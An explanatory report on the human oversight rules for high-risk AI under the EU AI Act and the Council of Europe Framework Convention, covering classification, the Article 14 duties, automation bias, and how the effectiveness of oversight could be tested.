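# Human oversight of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's instruments

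## The two legal regimes and the uses they cover

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people who can understand, question, override or stop an AI system supervise it while it is in use. European law calls for it where software helps to decide who gets asylum, a welfare payment or a job interview, or whom the police treat as a suspect. This law comes from two regimes. One is the European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The other is the Council of Europe's, which centres on the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI Act's main duties on oversight start to apply in December 2027, and the Convention does not yet have enough ratifications to take effect.

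### Two organisations, two kinds of law

The European Union (EU) consists of 27 states that make some of their laws through common institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, adopt them. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret them.

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. It is based in Strasbourg and has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Turkey, Switzerland and Ukraine. It promotes human rights, democracy and the rule of law, mainly through treaties, recommendations and the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against member states.

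The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it, and it puts duties directly on a software company in Milan or a police force in Lyon. The Framework Convention is a treaty. It binds only the states and organisations that ratify it, and only after it has entered into force, and each of them must then give effect to it through its own law. Signing comes before ratifying and announces an intention to be bound, but has little legal weight. The Convention therefore places its duties on governments, and a rejected job applicant or asylum seeker would usually be affected by them only through national or EU rules.

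### Providers and deployers

The AI Act splits most of its duties between two roles. A provider is whoever builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A firm that sells CV-ranking software is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to fill vacancies is a deployer. A welfare office that builds its own fraud model and runs it is both.

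An organisation can be a deployer without understanding or controlling the technology. The law firm Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's transparency rules, a separate part of the Act, tie the role to responsibility for whether and how a system is used. A company that hires an advertising agency but has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI does not become a deployer.

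The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out three ways in which a deployer can take on a provider's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, make a substantial modification to one, or change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general writing assistant to score job applicants would seem to fall under the third.

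### How a system becomes high-risk

The AI Act sets its strictest duties, short of a ban, for high-risk systems. Article 14 makes human oversight one of those duties, so a system's classification determines whether anyone has to provide for it.

To be covered, software must first be an AI system. The AI Act's definition requires it to infer from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that only executes rules written by people does not meet this definition, even if it automatically cuts off someone's benefits.

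Article 6 classifies AI as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if the product falls under the EU laws listed in Annex I and must pass a third-party conformity assessment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples. Article 6(2) covers the use cases in Annex III, a closed list in eight areas, which the Commission can amend only under set conditions. Nearly all the uses that raise questions of rights fall under Article 6(2).

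Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a company presents a general-purpose system as fit for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service will not exclude them if the marketing promotes them.

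For each area of Annex III, the table gives one high-risk use and a related use that is not high-risk. Most of the contrasts come from the Commission's draft, and the rest come from the AI Act itself and the Commission's overview page, *AI Act*.

| Area of Annex III | A high-risk use | A nearby use outside the category |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Searching CCTV footage for a suspect by comparing faces or gaits with a database | Matching a traveller's face to the photo in the traveller's own passport |
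| Critical infrastructure | A safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity | A component that serves only cybersecurity |
| Education | Proposing marks that count towards a final grade | Feedback on a language learner's pronunciation |
| Employment | Sorting CVs for a vacancy | Checking past hiring decisions for departures from company policy, if the tool profiles nobody |
| Essential services and benefits | Recommending whether someone should receive unemployment benefit | Routing a claim to the competent office |
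| Law enforcement | Estimating the risk that a particular person will reoffend | An accounting firm's own checks for money laundering |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping officials to examine an asylum application, including the reliability of its evidence | Filing scanned visa documents into fixed folders |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge to apply the law to the facts of a case | Anonymising judgments for publication |

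The AI Act does not ban high-risk systems, but one that meets all of the Act's requirements may still be unlawful under data protection law or national law. Some related practices are banned outright, such as predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still leave the category. Article 6(3) allows a provider to exempt it if it meets at least one of four conditions. The system may:

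- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing a finished text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating documents.

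All the conditions describe systems that do not materially influence the outcome. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the official who will read them already involves a value judgement, so a tool that does this is not performing a narrow procedural task. A tool that recommends an outcome in a specific case does not count as preparatory.

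The provider makes this assessment itself, without needing anyone outside the company to agree in advance. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, which severely limits the exemption. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Scoring how likely a benefit claimant is to commit fraud plainly counts, but sorting people by age or height need not, because it involves no assessment or prediction. Most of the contested systems in welfare, policing and hiring exist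 to evaluate individuals, so the profiling rule should keep most of them in the high-risk category whatever their providers argue.

### A human in the process does not change the category

The European Commission gives almost no weight in classification to the fact that a person takes the final decision, though vendors and public bodies often use this to defend a system. Classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, which a human at the end of the process does not change. Human oversight is a requirement that follows from high-risk status, so it cannot also exempt a system from that status.

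In the Commission's benefits example, a system scans applications for sickness benefit and flags those with signs of irregularity or fraud. A case handler then reviews each flagged file and judges whether the claim is fraudulent. The system does not reject any claims, but the Commission classes it as high-risk because its flags determine which claimants face extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. This seems right, because an innocent claimant whom the case handler clears after six weeks has still gone six weeks without money.

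Human involvement still matters in one respect, because a provider may cite it to show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. Some of the Commission's examples rely on this quite heavily. The Commission considers a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits exempt because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It takes the same view of a tool that transcribes and summarises an interview with a claimant, provided the case handler was present and can check the summary.

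These examples look weaker than the fraud flag. A summary's influence on a decision depends on whether a busy official goes back to the reports, and that depends on the workplace rather than the software. If the official reads only the summary, an omission in it can decide the case. Because the system is exempt, the AI Act's high-risk duties, including oversight, would not apply to it. The draft rejects human review as a general excuse but relies on it, untested, for a class of tools that offices are likely to adopt in large numbers.

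The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. The Commission published them as a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to its notice on the *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so yet, and the examples could change.

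### When the AI Act's rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems under Annex III were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for products under Annex I a year later.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those dates. It moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, mainly because technical standards were lacking. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing note last updated in October 2026, in 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first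 standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The new dates apply even if the other standards are not ready, and Legal 500 warns companies not to count on a further extension.

According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that reaches the market or enters service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The recitals apply this test to each type and model, which suggests that a vendor could go on selling an unchanged recruitment tool after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. Under the Commission's draft, which otherwise uses the old dates on this point, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A fraud model that a welfare office runs today could therefore stay outside the AI Act's oversight rules for nearly four more years.

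### Where the Framework Convention stands

The foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's member states adopted the Convention in Strasbourg in May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September that year. Countries outside Europe may join. The Convention will enter into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it.

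On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, among them the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova, and no later ratification seems to have followed. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Four more are needed, at least three of them from member states. The EU's 27 countries cannot easily supply them, because the EU signed as a bloc, agreements it concludes bind its members, and none of the 27 is listed as a signatory in its own right.

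The treaty record gives no date for the Convention's entry into force, although some web pages include one. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the Convention had enough ratifications, including those of the United Kingdom, France and Norway, and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. According to the treaty record, the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France is not a separate signatory.

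Parties to the Convention have some choice in how they deal with private companies. In a declaration attached to its ratification, the EU said it will apply the Convention's principles to them through the AI Act. The treaty will therefore add few separate rules for a bank or an employer in the EU. It could matter more in countries such as the United Kingdom or Switzerland, which have signed it and are outside the AI Act's territory.

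### Rights-sensitive uses

This report calls a use of AI rights-sensitive if the system's output can restrict a person's liberty, legal status, income, work, education or privacy. Examples include uses in policing, asylum, welfare, credit, hiring, examinations, the courts and biometric identification, whether or not the AI Act covers the particular software. These uses matter most to the case for human oversight, but neither regime has a legal term for them, and "high-risk" does not quite fit. It includes lifts and water pumps, where oversight mostly means noticing a malfunction in time. It excludes fraud checks built on fixed rules, tools exempt under Article 6(3) and older systems that nobody has redesigned, though all of these can deprive a person of income.

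## What counts as human oversight, and what does not

In a benefits office like the one in the Commission's example, a risk score flags some claims as possible fraud, and an official goes through the flagged claims and decides whether to stop the payments. Whether this counts as oversight of the score depends on whether she would notice a wrong flag and what she could do about it.

### A working definition

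*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The definition came from a week-long meeting of researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, in the summer of 2025.

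In the benefits office, an official might spot an absurd score by luck while looking for a phone number. This is useful, but it isn't deliberate oversight, because nobody gave her the task or the time to do it again. Monitoring needs a measure, such as the share of past flags that turned out to be wrong. Intervening can mean correcting one output, referring the file to a more senior official, or stopping use of the score altogether.

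Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. At the first, the official takes over files that the system cannot handle. At the second, she detects its errors and overrides them. At the third, she and the system together outperform either one alone, which is much harder because she must also leave correct outputs unchanged. The definition does not specify how much risk reduction is enough, so an office can always meet its target by setting it low enough.

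### Activities that resemble oversight

The official spends most of her day deciding claims, with the score as one piece of advice. Gaube and colleagues place this work in a "task layer", which people in an "oversight layer" monitor. One person can work in both layers. The official is deciding when she asks whether a claimant is entitled to the money, and overseeing when she asks whether the score deserves any weight in this file, perhaps because the income record behind it belongs to someone with the same name. Their example is hiring software that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100. A manager uses the scores to choose whom to invite, and separately checks whether poor sound or an accent has garbled the transcript behind a score.

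Holding both roles creates conflicting goals. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness, but can correct it only by inviting people who look weaker. An official who must clear a queue but doubts the tool that sorts it faces a similar conflict.

In human review, a second official looks at a file again because the claimant has complained. This can restore the payment, but it starts only if the claimant realises something went wrong and objects. An overseer checks even when nobody complains. The two overlap, since Sterz and colleagues count reversing a faulty decision as one way to exercise oversight, but the law treats them separately. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to human intervention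 in certain automated decisions, whatever supervision the office has in place.

Regulators, auditors and courts provide institutional oversight by examining how the system works across many claims. An auditor who compares thousands of flags might find that the score selects single parents far more often than their fraud rate warrants, which no official could tell from her own case files. But audits usually take place after the payments have stopped.

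Writers disagree about how much of this to call human oversight. Gaube and colleagues include people who track a system's overall performance (systemic oversight) or enforce legal and contractual duties (compliance oversight). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a narrower view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) deals mainly with real-time supervision, in which a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Real-time supervision matters to a claimant whose rent is due on Friday, though an audit may do more for people the system scores next year.

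An official may also be merely present, signing whatever suspensions the score produces because the procedure requires a signature. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to developers and commentators using the phrase "human in the loop" to make such systems look safe. They point to an early loop in an engineering diagram of a remotely controlled machine, where signals ran from sensors to an operator and commands ran back. A system that sorts benefit claims has no such return path. They advise asking what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it. Gaube and colleagues add that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they had no means of preventing. The official's signature would then protect the office without helping claimants.

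### In the loop and on the loop

Wilson and colleagues want people to use the loop metaphor much less. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep it but define its terms by what the person's action causes. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent or change them. They compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

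Suppose the score flags a claimant who already receives a benefit. In one office, the payment stops only if the official signs the suspension. In another, it stops after five days unless she cancels the suspension. She has the same file and score in both offices, but if she is off sick, the claimant keeps his money only in the first.

A compulsory signature is a gate even if the official never reads the file, because the definition concerns only causes. Whether the official is in the loop also depends on the process. She may be in the loop for the suspension but not for the flag, which the Commission treats as consequential in its own right.

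People on the loop differ in when they can act. Baum and Laux call supervision synchronous if the person can step in before an output takes effect. This includes holding back a week's suspensions until someone has checked them. In asynchronous supervision, the person reads the logs afterwards and can change only how the system treats later claims. In anticipatory supervision, the person sets limits in advance, such as barring the score from triggering suspensions for families with young children, and revises them as results come in.

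Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". They place the overseer on the loop, because she supervises a process that would run without her. Someone in the loop can also be an overseer, but only by taking on a second role.

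Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and many people read it as requiring a human step in every decision. Baum and Laux argue that well-run supervision under Article 14 of the AI Act, which calls for effective oversight, may protect people better. An official who clicks "approve" all day satisfies a rule that requires only that a human take part, but not one that requires her oversight to work.

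The claim is plausible, but it compares good supervision with a bad human step. A fairer comparison is with a good human step, which has an advantage in the benefits office because payments continue while the official decides. Supervision may also be harder to do well. Baum and Laux themselves note that it demands sustained vigilance from someone who is not taking part in the work, and they offer no measurements that would settle the comparison. The case for supervision looks strongest where volume is high. An official who must sign 300 suspensions a day can hardly read any of them. She might protect more people by properly examining the 20 most doubtful ones, if there is a reliable way to identify them.

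### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person in the right position may still achieve nothing. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what someone needs in order to do that. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an office that ignores her objections by default.
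- Epistemic access: she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each available action would lead to. She need not know everything.
- Self-control: she can choose any course of action open to her and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, as can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives suitable weight to the interests of everyone affected.

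Sterz and colleagues group the first three conditions as moral responsibility, so they also define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context. The EDPS adopts the list but replaces self-control with "agency", which it explains as the ability to override a decision. That is nearly the same as causal power, and it doesn't cover officials who are tired or bored.

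An official may know that a score has wrongly counted a student loan as income but be unable to stop the resulting suspension, because it takes effect overnight and her note goes to an inbox that nobody reads. She lacks causal power and, on the account of Sterz and colleagues, is not morally responsible for the suspension, even if her name is on the letter. Powerlessness may also affect how she does the rest of her job. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured how people felt, which may differ from what they knew, but officials who feel this way might well stop looking closely.

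The official might instead have the power to stop the decision but no way to see the error. Her screen shows a high score and an override button, but no information about the loan. She would have to guess when to override, and her decisions could easily be worse than the score. An explanation of the score would help only if it exposed the mistake, and the EDPS cautions that explanations tend to clarify routine cases and can give users false confidence in unusual ones. She needs to see the income record. Sterz and colleagues point out that the AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do covers the system's output but does not mention its input, where this error lies.

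An official who approves everything may have an override button and a record of her decisions, but her behaviour alone doesn't show what is missing from her oversight. She may have only two minutes per file, too little to learn anything from it. She may be exhausted or think that most claimants cheat. Or she may have to file a report whenever she overrides the score, which Sterz and colleagues expect could deter overrides. The EDPS treats Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, as a failure of intentions, because staff could in theory override the notices but management put volume before accuracy. Better knowledge of the software would have done little to change that. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, though satisfying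 work could make good intentions more likely.

An override rate of zero proves little, since the score may have been right every time. A high rate is not reassuring either, because the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a need for frequent intervention as a sign that the system is not ready for use. The checklist also recommends planting anomalies where this would harm nobody, which is a better test because an official who approves the planted errors is not overseeing the system.

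### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias causes errors of commission, as when the official suspends an honest claimant because his score was high, and errors of omission, as when she overlooks an underpayment because the system did not flag it.

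The bias can defeat oversight even in an office that appears to meet every condition. An official may have a working override button, the full file, a reasonable workload, proper training and a sincere wish to treat claimants fairly. If the score is right for six months, she learns that checking it rarely changes anything, and Sterz and colleagues accept that it is then rational for her to attend to other tasks. Psychologists call the result "learned carelessness". She opens the file less and less often, so when the score is wrong, she lacks the knowledge that the office made available to her. Strictly speaking, the conditions are not met at that moment, but an inspector who checked her job description, access rights and training certificate would find nothing wrong. A more reliable system makes this more likely, because she has fewer reasons to check.

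Expertise does not seem to eliminate automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, reports the bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The review predates today's AI systems, and Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about training that confronts people with a system's errors. Both could be right if such training helps people catch more errors without removing the bias.

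The score also affects how the official reads the file. Sterz and colleagues describe an anchoring effect, in which someone who sees a high risk score first selectively notices the facts that fit it. One remedy is to withhold the output until people have formed their own view. This is difficult in the benefits office, because the official knows the file is on her desk because it was flagged. The office could mix in unflagged files without marking them, though this would take more staff time. If it does nothing and she accepts flags mainly because a machine produced them, the EDPS would regard the decisions as equivalent to automated ones.

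The AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a firm that builds a risk-scoring system can put a warning on an official's screen, but the official's office decides how many cases she has to review and whether she gets credit for clearing them.

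## What providers must build into a system

Article 14 of the AI Act makes providers responsible for building systems that people can oversee. A firm that develops a fraud score must do this before supplying the score to a benefits office. The office has duties under Article 26, mostly about staff. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page in its online edition of the Act, marks no amendments to the article as of 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not change the core requirements, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

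### The general duty

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider therefore cannot rely only on tests before the sale. A firm that delivers the system's score as a bare number in a spreadsheet would struggle to show that it had complied.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must consider both the intended use and any misuse it could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters especially where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. If a fraud score often misjudges people with irregular earnings, the provider should try to fix the score before asking officials to watch for the remaining errors.

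Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, for example by blocking a suspension until the official has opened the income record. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a second check on every suspension for a family with children. Either kind may be enough alone, so some providers could comply through written instructions if these match the risk.

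A measure left to the deployer also has to be realistic. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the provision into questions for people who build hiring tools on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It asks whether measures left to the deployer are feasible, and whether provider and deployer keep exchanging information as new risks emerge. If an employer bought a CV-ranking tool to handle 4,000 applications per vacancy, telling its recruiters to read every CV would be pointless.

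### Five abilities, in a benefits office and a hiring team

Under paragraph 4, providers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things. The Spanish supervisor, AESIA (2025), explains them in a non-binding guide for a pilot scheme in which companies try out the AI Act's requirements. One of the guide's two running examples is an invented system that proposes how much aid a family should receive.

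**Understand and monitor.** Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. AESIA wants aid officials to receive plain-language information on how accurate the system's predictions have been, whether similar families get similar results, and what the system predicted and decided in each case. For the fraud score, this might mean a monthly figure for wrong flags, broken down by type of claimant. A hiring tool could warn recruiters that it reads scanned CVs badly.

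Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of **automation bias**, especially if the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether staff notice. For example, an aid system might suggest a sum that plainly doesn't fit a family's income, and the official would have to mark it as wrong and enter the right range. AESIA would confine this mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. That is sensible, but people who know they are in a test are likely to check more carefully than they do in their normal work.

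AESIA also reads this provision as a reminder that final responsibility lies with the people who use the system, though the text doesn't mention responsibility. Telling an official that she will take the blame may make her more careful, but it doesn't give her time or information, and it benefits the provider.

Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using the tools and methods available. An official who sees a fraud score of 82 needs to know whether it means an 82% chance of fraud, a higher score than 82% of claimants, or something less definite. A recruiter needs to know whether a ranking compares applicants with one another or with the job description. AESIA recommends starting with general explanations and moving to specific ones, adapting the language to the reader, and giving counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. For example, a counterfactual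 might show that a claim would not have been flagged if two income records had matched, so the official could check those records.

**Disregard, override or reverse.** Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to set its output aside. Disregarding a score means deciding without it, so software that blocks a file until the official accepts or rejects the score does not meet this requirement. Overriding means replacing the output with the official's own decision. Reversing means undoing an output that has already had effects, which is harder. If a score has stopped a payment and also sent a warning to the housing office, restoring the payment does not undo the warning. A recruiter using a hiring tool must at least be able to find the applicants it ranked low. If the screen shows only the top 20, she cannot override the exclusion of anyone else.

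**Stopping the system.** Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a machine, a safe state usually means that nothing moves. For a benefits system, it should mean that existing payments continue when scoring stops, so that the halt doesn't harm claimants. A halted hiring tool should leave applications open for people to read. AESIA adds that an organisation may need a continuity plan so that work can resume without the system.

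In its aid example, AESIA goes further than the text and recommends that an official validate every proposed sum. It doesn't favour letting the system act and having people correct it later, because harm to rights may be hard to undo. Baum and Laux are more favourable to supervision, but partly because their category of a person "on the loop" is broader than AESIA's, which covers only correction after the event.

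### What changed after the 2021 proposal

Article 14 of the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already had the same structure as the final article and nearly the same list of abilities, but negotiators changed several phrases.

| Point | Proposal, April 2021 | Final text | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of measures | No general rule | "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" | Asks more of riskier systems and less of others |
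| Qualifier on the abilities | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" | Lets providers argue about cost |
| Understanding | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | Drops a standard that few overseers could meet |
| Anomalies | Detect and address signs of them "as soon as possible" | Monitor with a view to detecting and addressing them | Removes the express demand for speed |
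| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure | The same, with a halt "in a safe state" | Adds protection |

The change from "fully" to "properly" probably weakens protection for affected people only slightly. Even the developers of a complex model don't fully understand it, so the proposal, read literally, would have kept many systems off the market or encouraged providers to certify something untrue. An official can question a fraud score without understanding the mathematics behind it, but she needs to know that it does badly with seasonal workers.

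The word "relevant" is riskier because the provider decides what counts, and might treat poor performance on a small group of claimants as irrelevant. Article 13 of the AI Act limits this discretion by requiring the instructions for use to cover known circumstances that may create risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups.

Removing "as soon as possible" seems a real loss. Under the proposal, a provider whose monitoring screen revealed a fault only in a quarterly report would have had to justify the delay. It can now argue more easily that a quarterly report is enough, although three months without income is a long time for someone wrongly flagged. The general requirement that oversight be effective may still require faster detection, but an official or regulator would have to argue for that.

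The text requires "proportionate" measures but doesn't say what they must be proportionate to, so complying could be more or less expensive than it appears. A small vendor may say that trials with real officials are out of proportion to the price of its licence. But if the measures must be proportionate to the potential harm, a score that can stop someone's income would justify quite expensive trials. Laux and Ruschemeier see a deeper problem in the Act's mixture of two legal traditions. Product safety law accepts a baseline level of risk, whereas fundamental rights law uses proportionality to protect each person as far as possible. A provider that judges its own product has an incentive to prefer the product safety reading.

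The original proposal already mentioned automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain why. They quote a European Parliament opinion that cites experiments and warns that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, and that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. The Act's recitals, which explain its purposes, no longer include that explanation, so providers get the term and a short definition without the research behind it. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias.

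### Risk management, instructions and logs

Oversight depends on other duties in the same part of the AI Act. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable.

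This order matters because Article 14(3), on oversight, doesn't rank built-in measures above those left to the deployer, while Article 9 does prefer solutions in the design. If a provider could block suspensions based on mismatched names, it shouldn't just warn about them in the manual. Otherwise, a firm could rely on the official because that is cheaper than fixing the product.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that describe its accuracy, limitations and oversight measures. The provider uses these instructions to explain the measures that the deployer must carry out. A vague line such as "users should exercise professional judgement" gives an official no information about when the system's score tends to be wrong.

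Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that people can trace its operation and identify risks. It sets out in detail what logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for a face. A benefits system's log therefore need not expressly record whether the official opened the file, how long she spent on it or whether she changed the outcome. Without those details, nobody can calculate how often officials override the system or tell whether they considered a case carefully before agreeing with the system's output.

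*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a related point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. A log can satisfy at least part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight, because it doesn't connect what the system did to the question an investigator has to answer. A list of scores and times may prove that the software ran on a given day, but not that anyone was able to see that a score was wrong. AESIA recommends recording both the action that the system proposed or took and the one that the responsible person finally took. This would be an inexpensive improvement for most offices.

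### Oversight that works, or a design that permits it

The central ambiguity in Article 14 of the AI Act is how much the provider must achieve. It may be enough to build in explanations, a warning about automation bias and a working override, or the provider may also have to show that people who use these features catch errors.

The wording partly supports each view. People must be "enabled" to do the five things, the system must be one that they "can" oversee, and oversight need only "aim" to reduce risk. The provider also has no control over a benefits office's staffing or targets. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for oversight failures, interprets the provision as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. But AESIA holds that effective oversight requires a human to be present at some point in the process.

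However, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" sets the legal standard, so a provider must assess whether its measures to raise awareness of automation bias succeed. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notification requirement and display a message saying that the bias exists. They think the provision should require measures that make the bias less likely. Warnings alone seem unlikely to work, given Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

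Laux and Ruschemeier have the stronger argument, though perhaps not an entirely convincing one. The word "can" means that the provider doesn't guarantee good oversight in every office. But what people can do with a product is a fact about people, which a list of features doesn't establish. Suppose a firm plants an obvious error in a trial and 19 of 20 experienced officials approve it, working at the speed the firm advertises. It would be odd to say that people can effectively oversee this system because the override button works.

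Paragraph 2 supports the same conclusion because it covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include use outside the intended purpose that results from foreseeable human behaviour. If the instructions tell officials to review every flag, approving flags unread is arguably such misuse, and decades of research on automation make it foreseeable. A provider that designs only for attentive officials would then be ignoring a risk the Act requires it to consider.

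The provider's responsibility still has limits. Universiteit Leiden (2026) summarises a book chapter in which the legal scholar Melanie Fink groups the Act's requirements for effective oversight around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The provider can do a lot about understanding, but much less about the other two. It could fairly be held responsible for a confusing screen, or for failing to warn that an official needs ten minutes per file, but hardly for an office's decision to allow only two minutes after reading that warning.

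The stronger reading matters most for AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the five abilities assume a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents in practice. A recruitment agent might search for candidates, write to some of them and arrange interviews before a recruiter looks at anything, so she would have no single output to override in time. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), if reacting to an agent's behaviour is not effective enough, the requirement that oversight be effective obliges providers to design for it in advance as well. On the weaker reading, the recruitment agent's provider could argue that its stop button is enough.

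### Measuring whether oversight works

Showing that human oversight works is harder than showing that a system has a button for it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches legal requirements to checks, one of which is confirming that a human operator can take control at any time. An engineer could do this in an afternoon. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive empirical evaluations of oversight.

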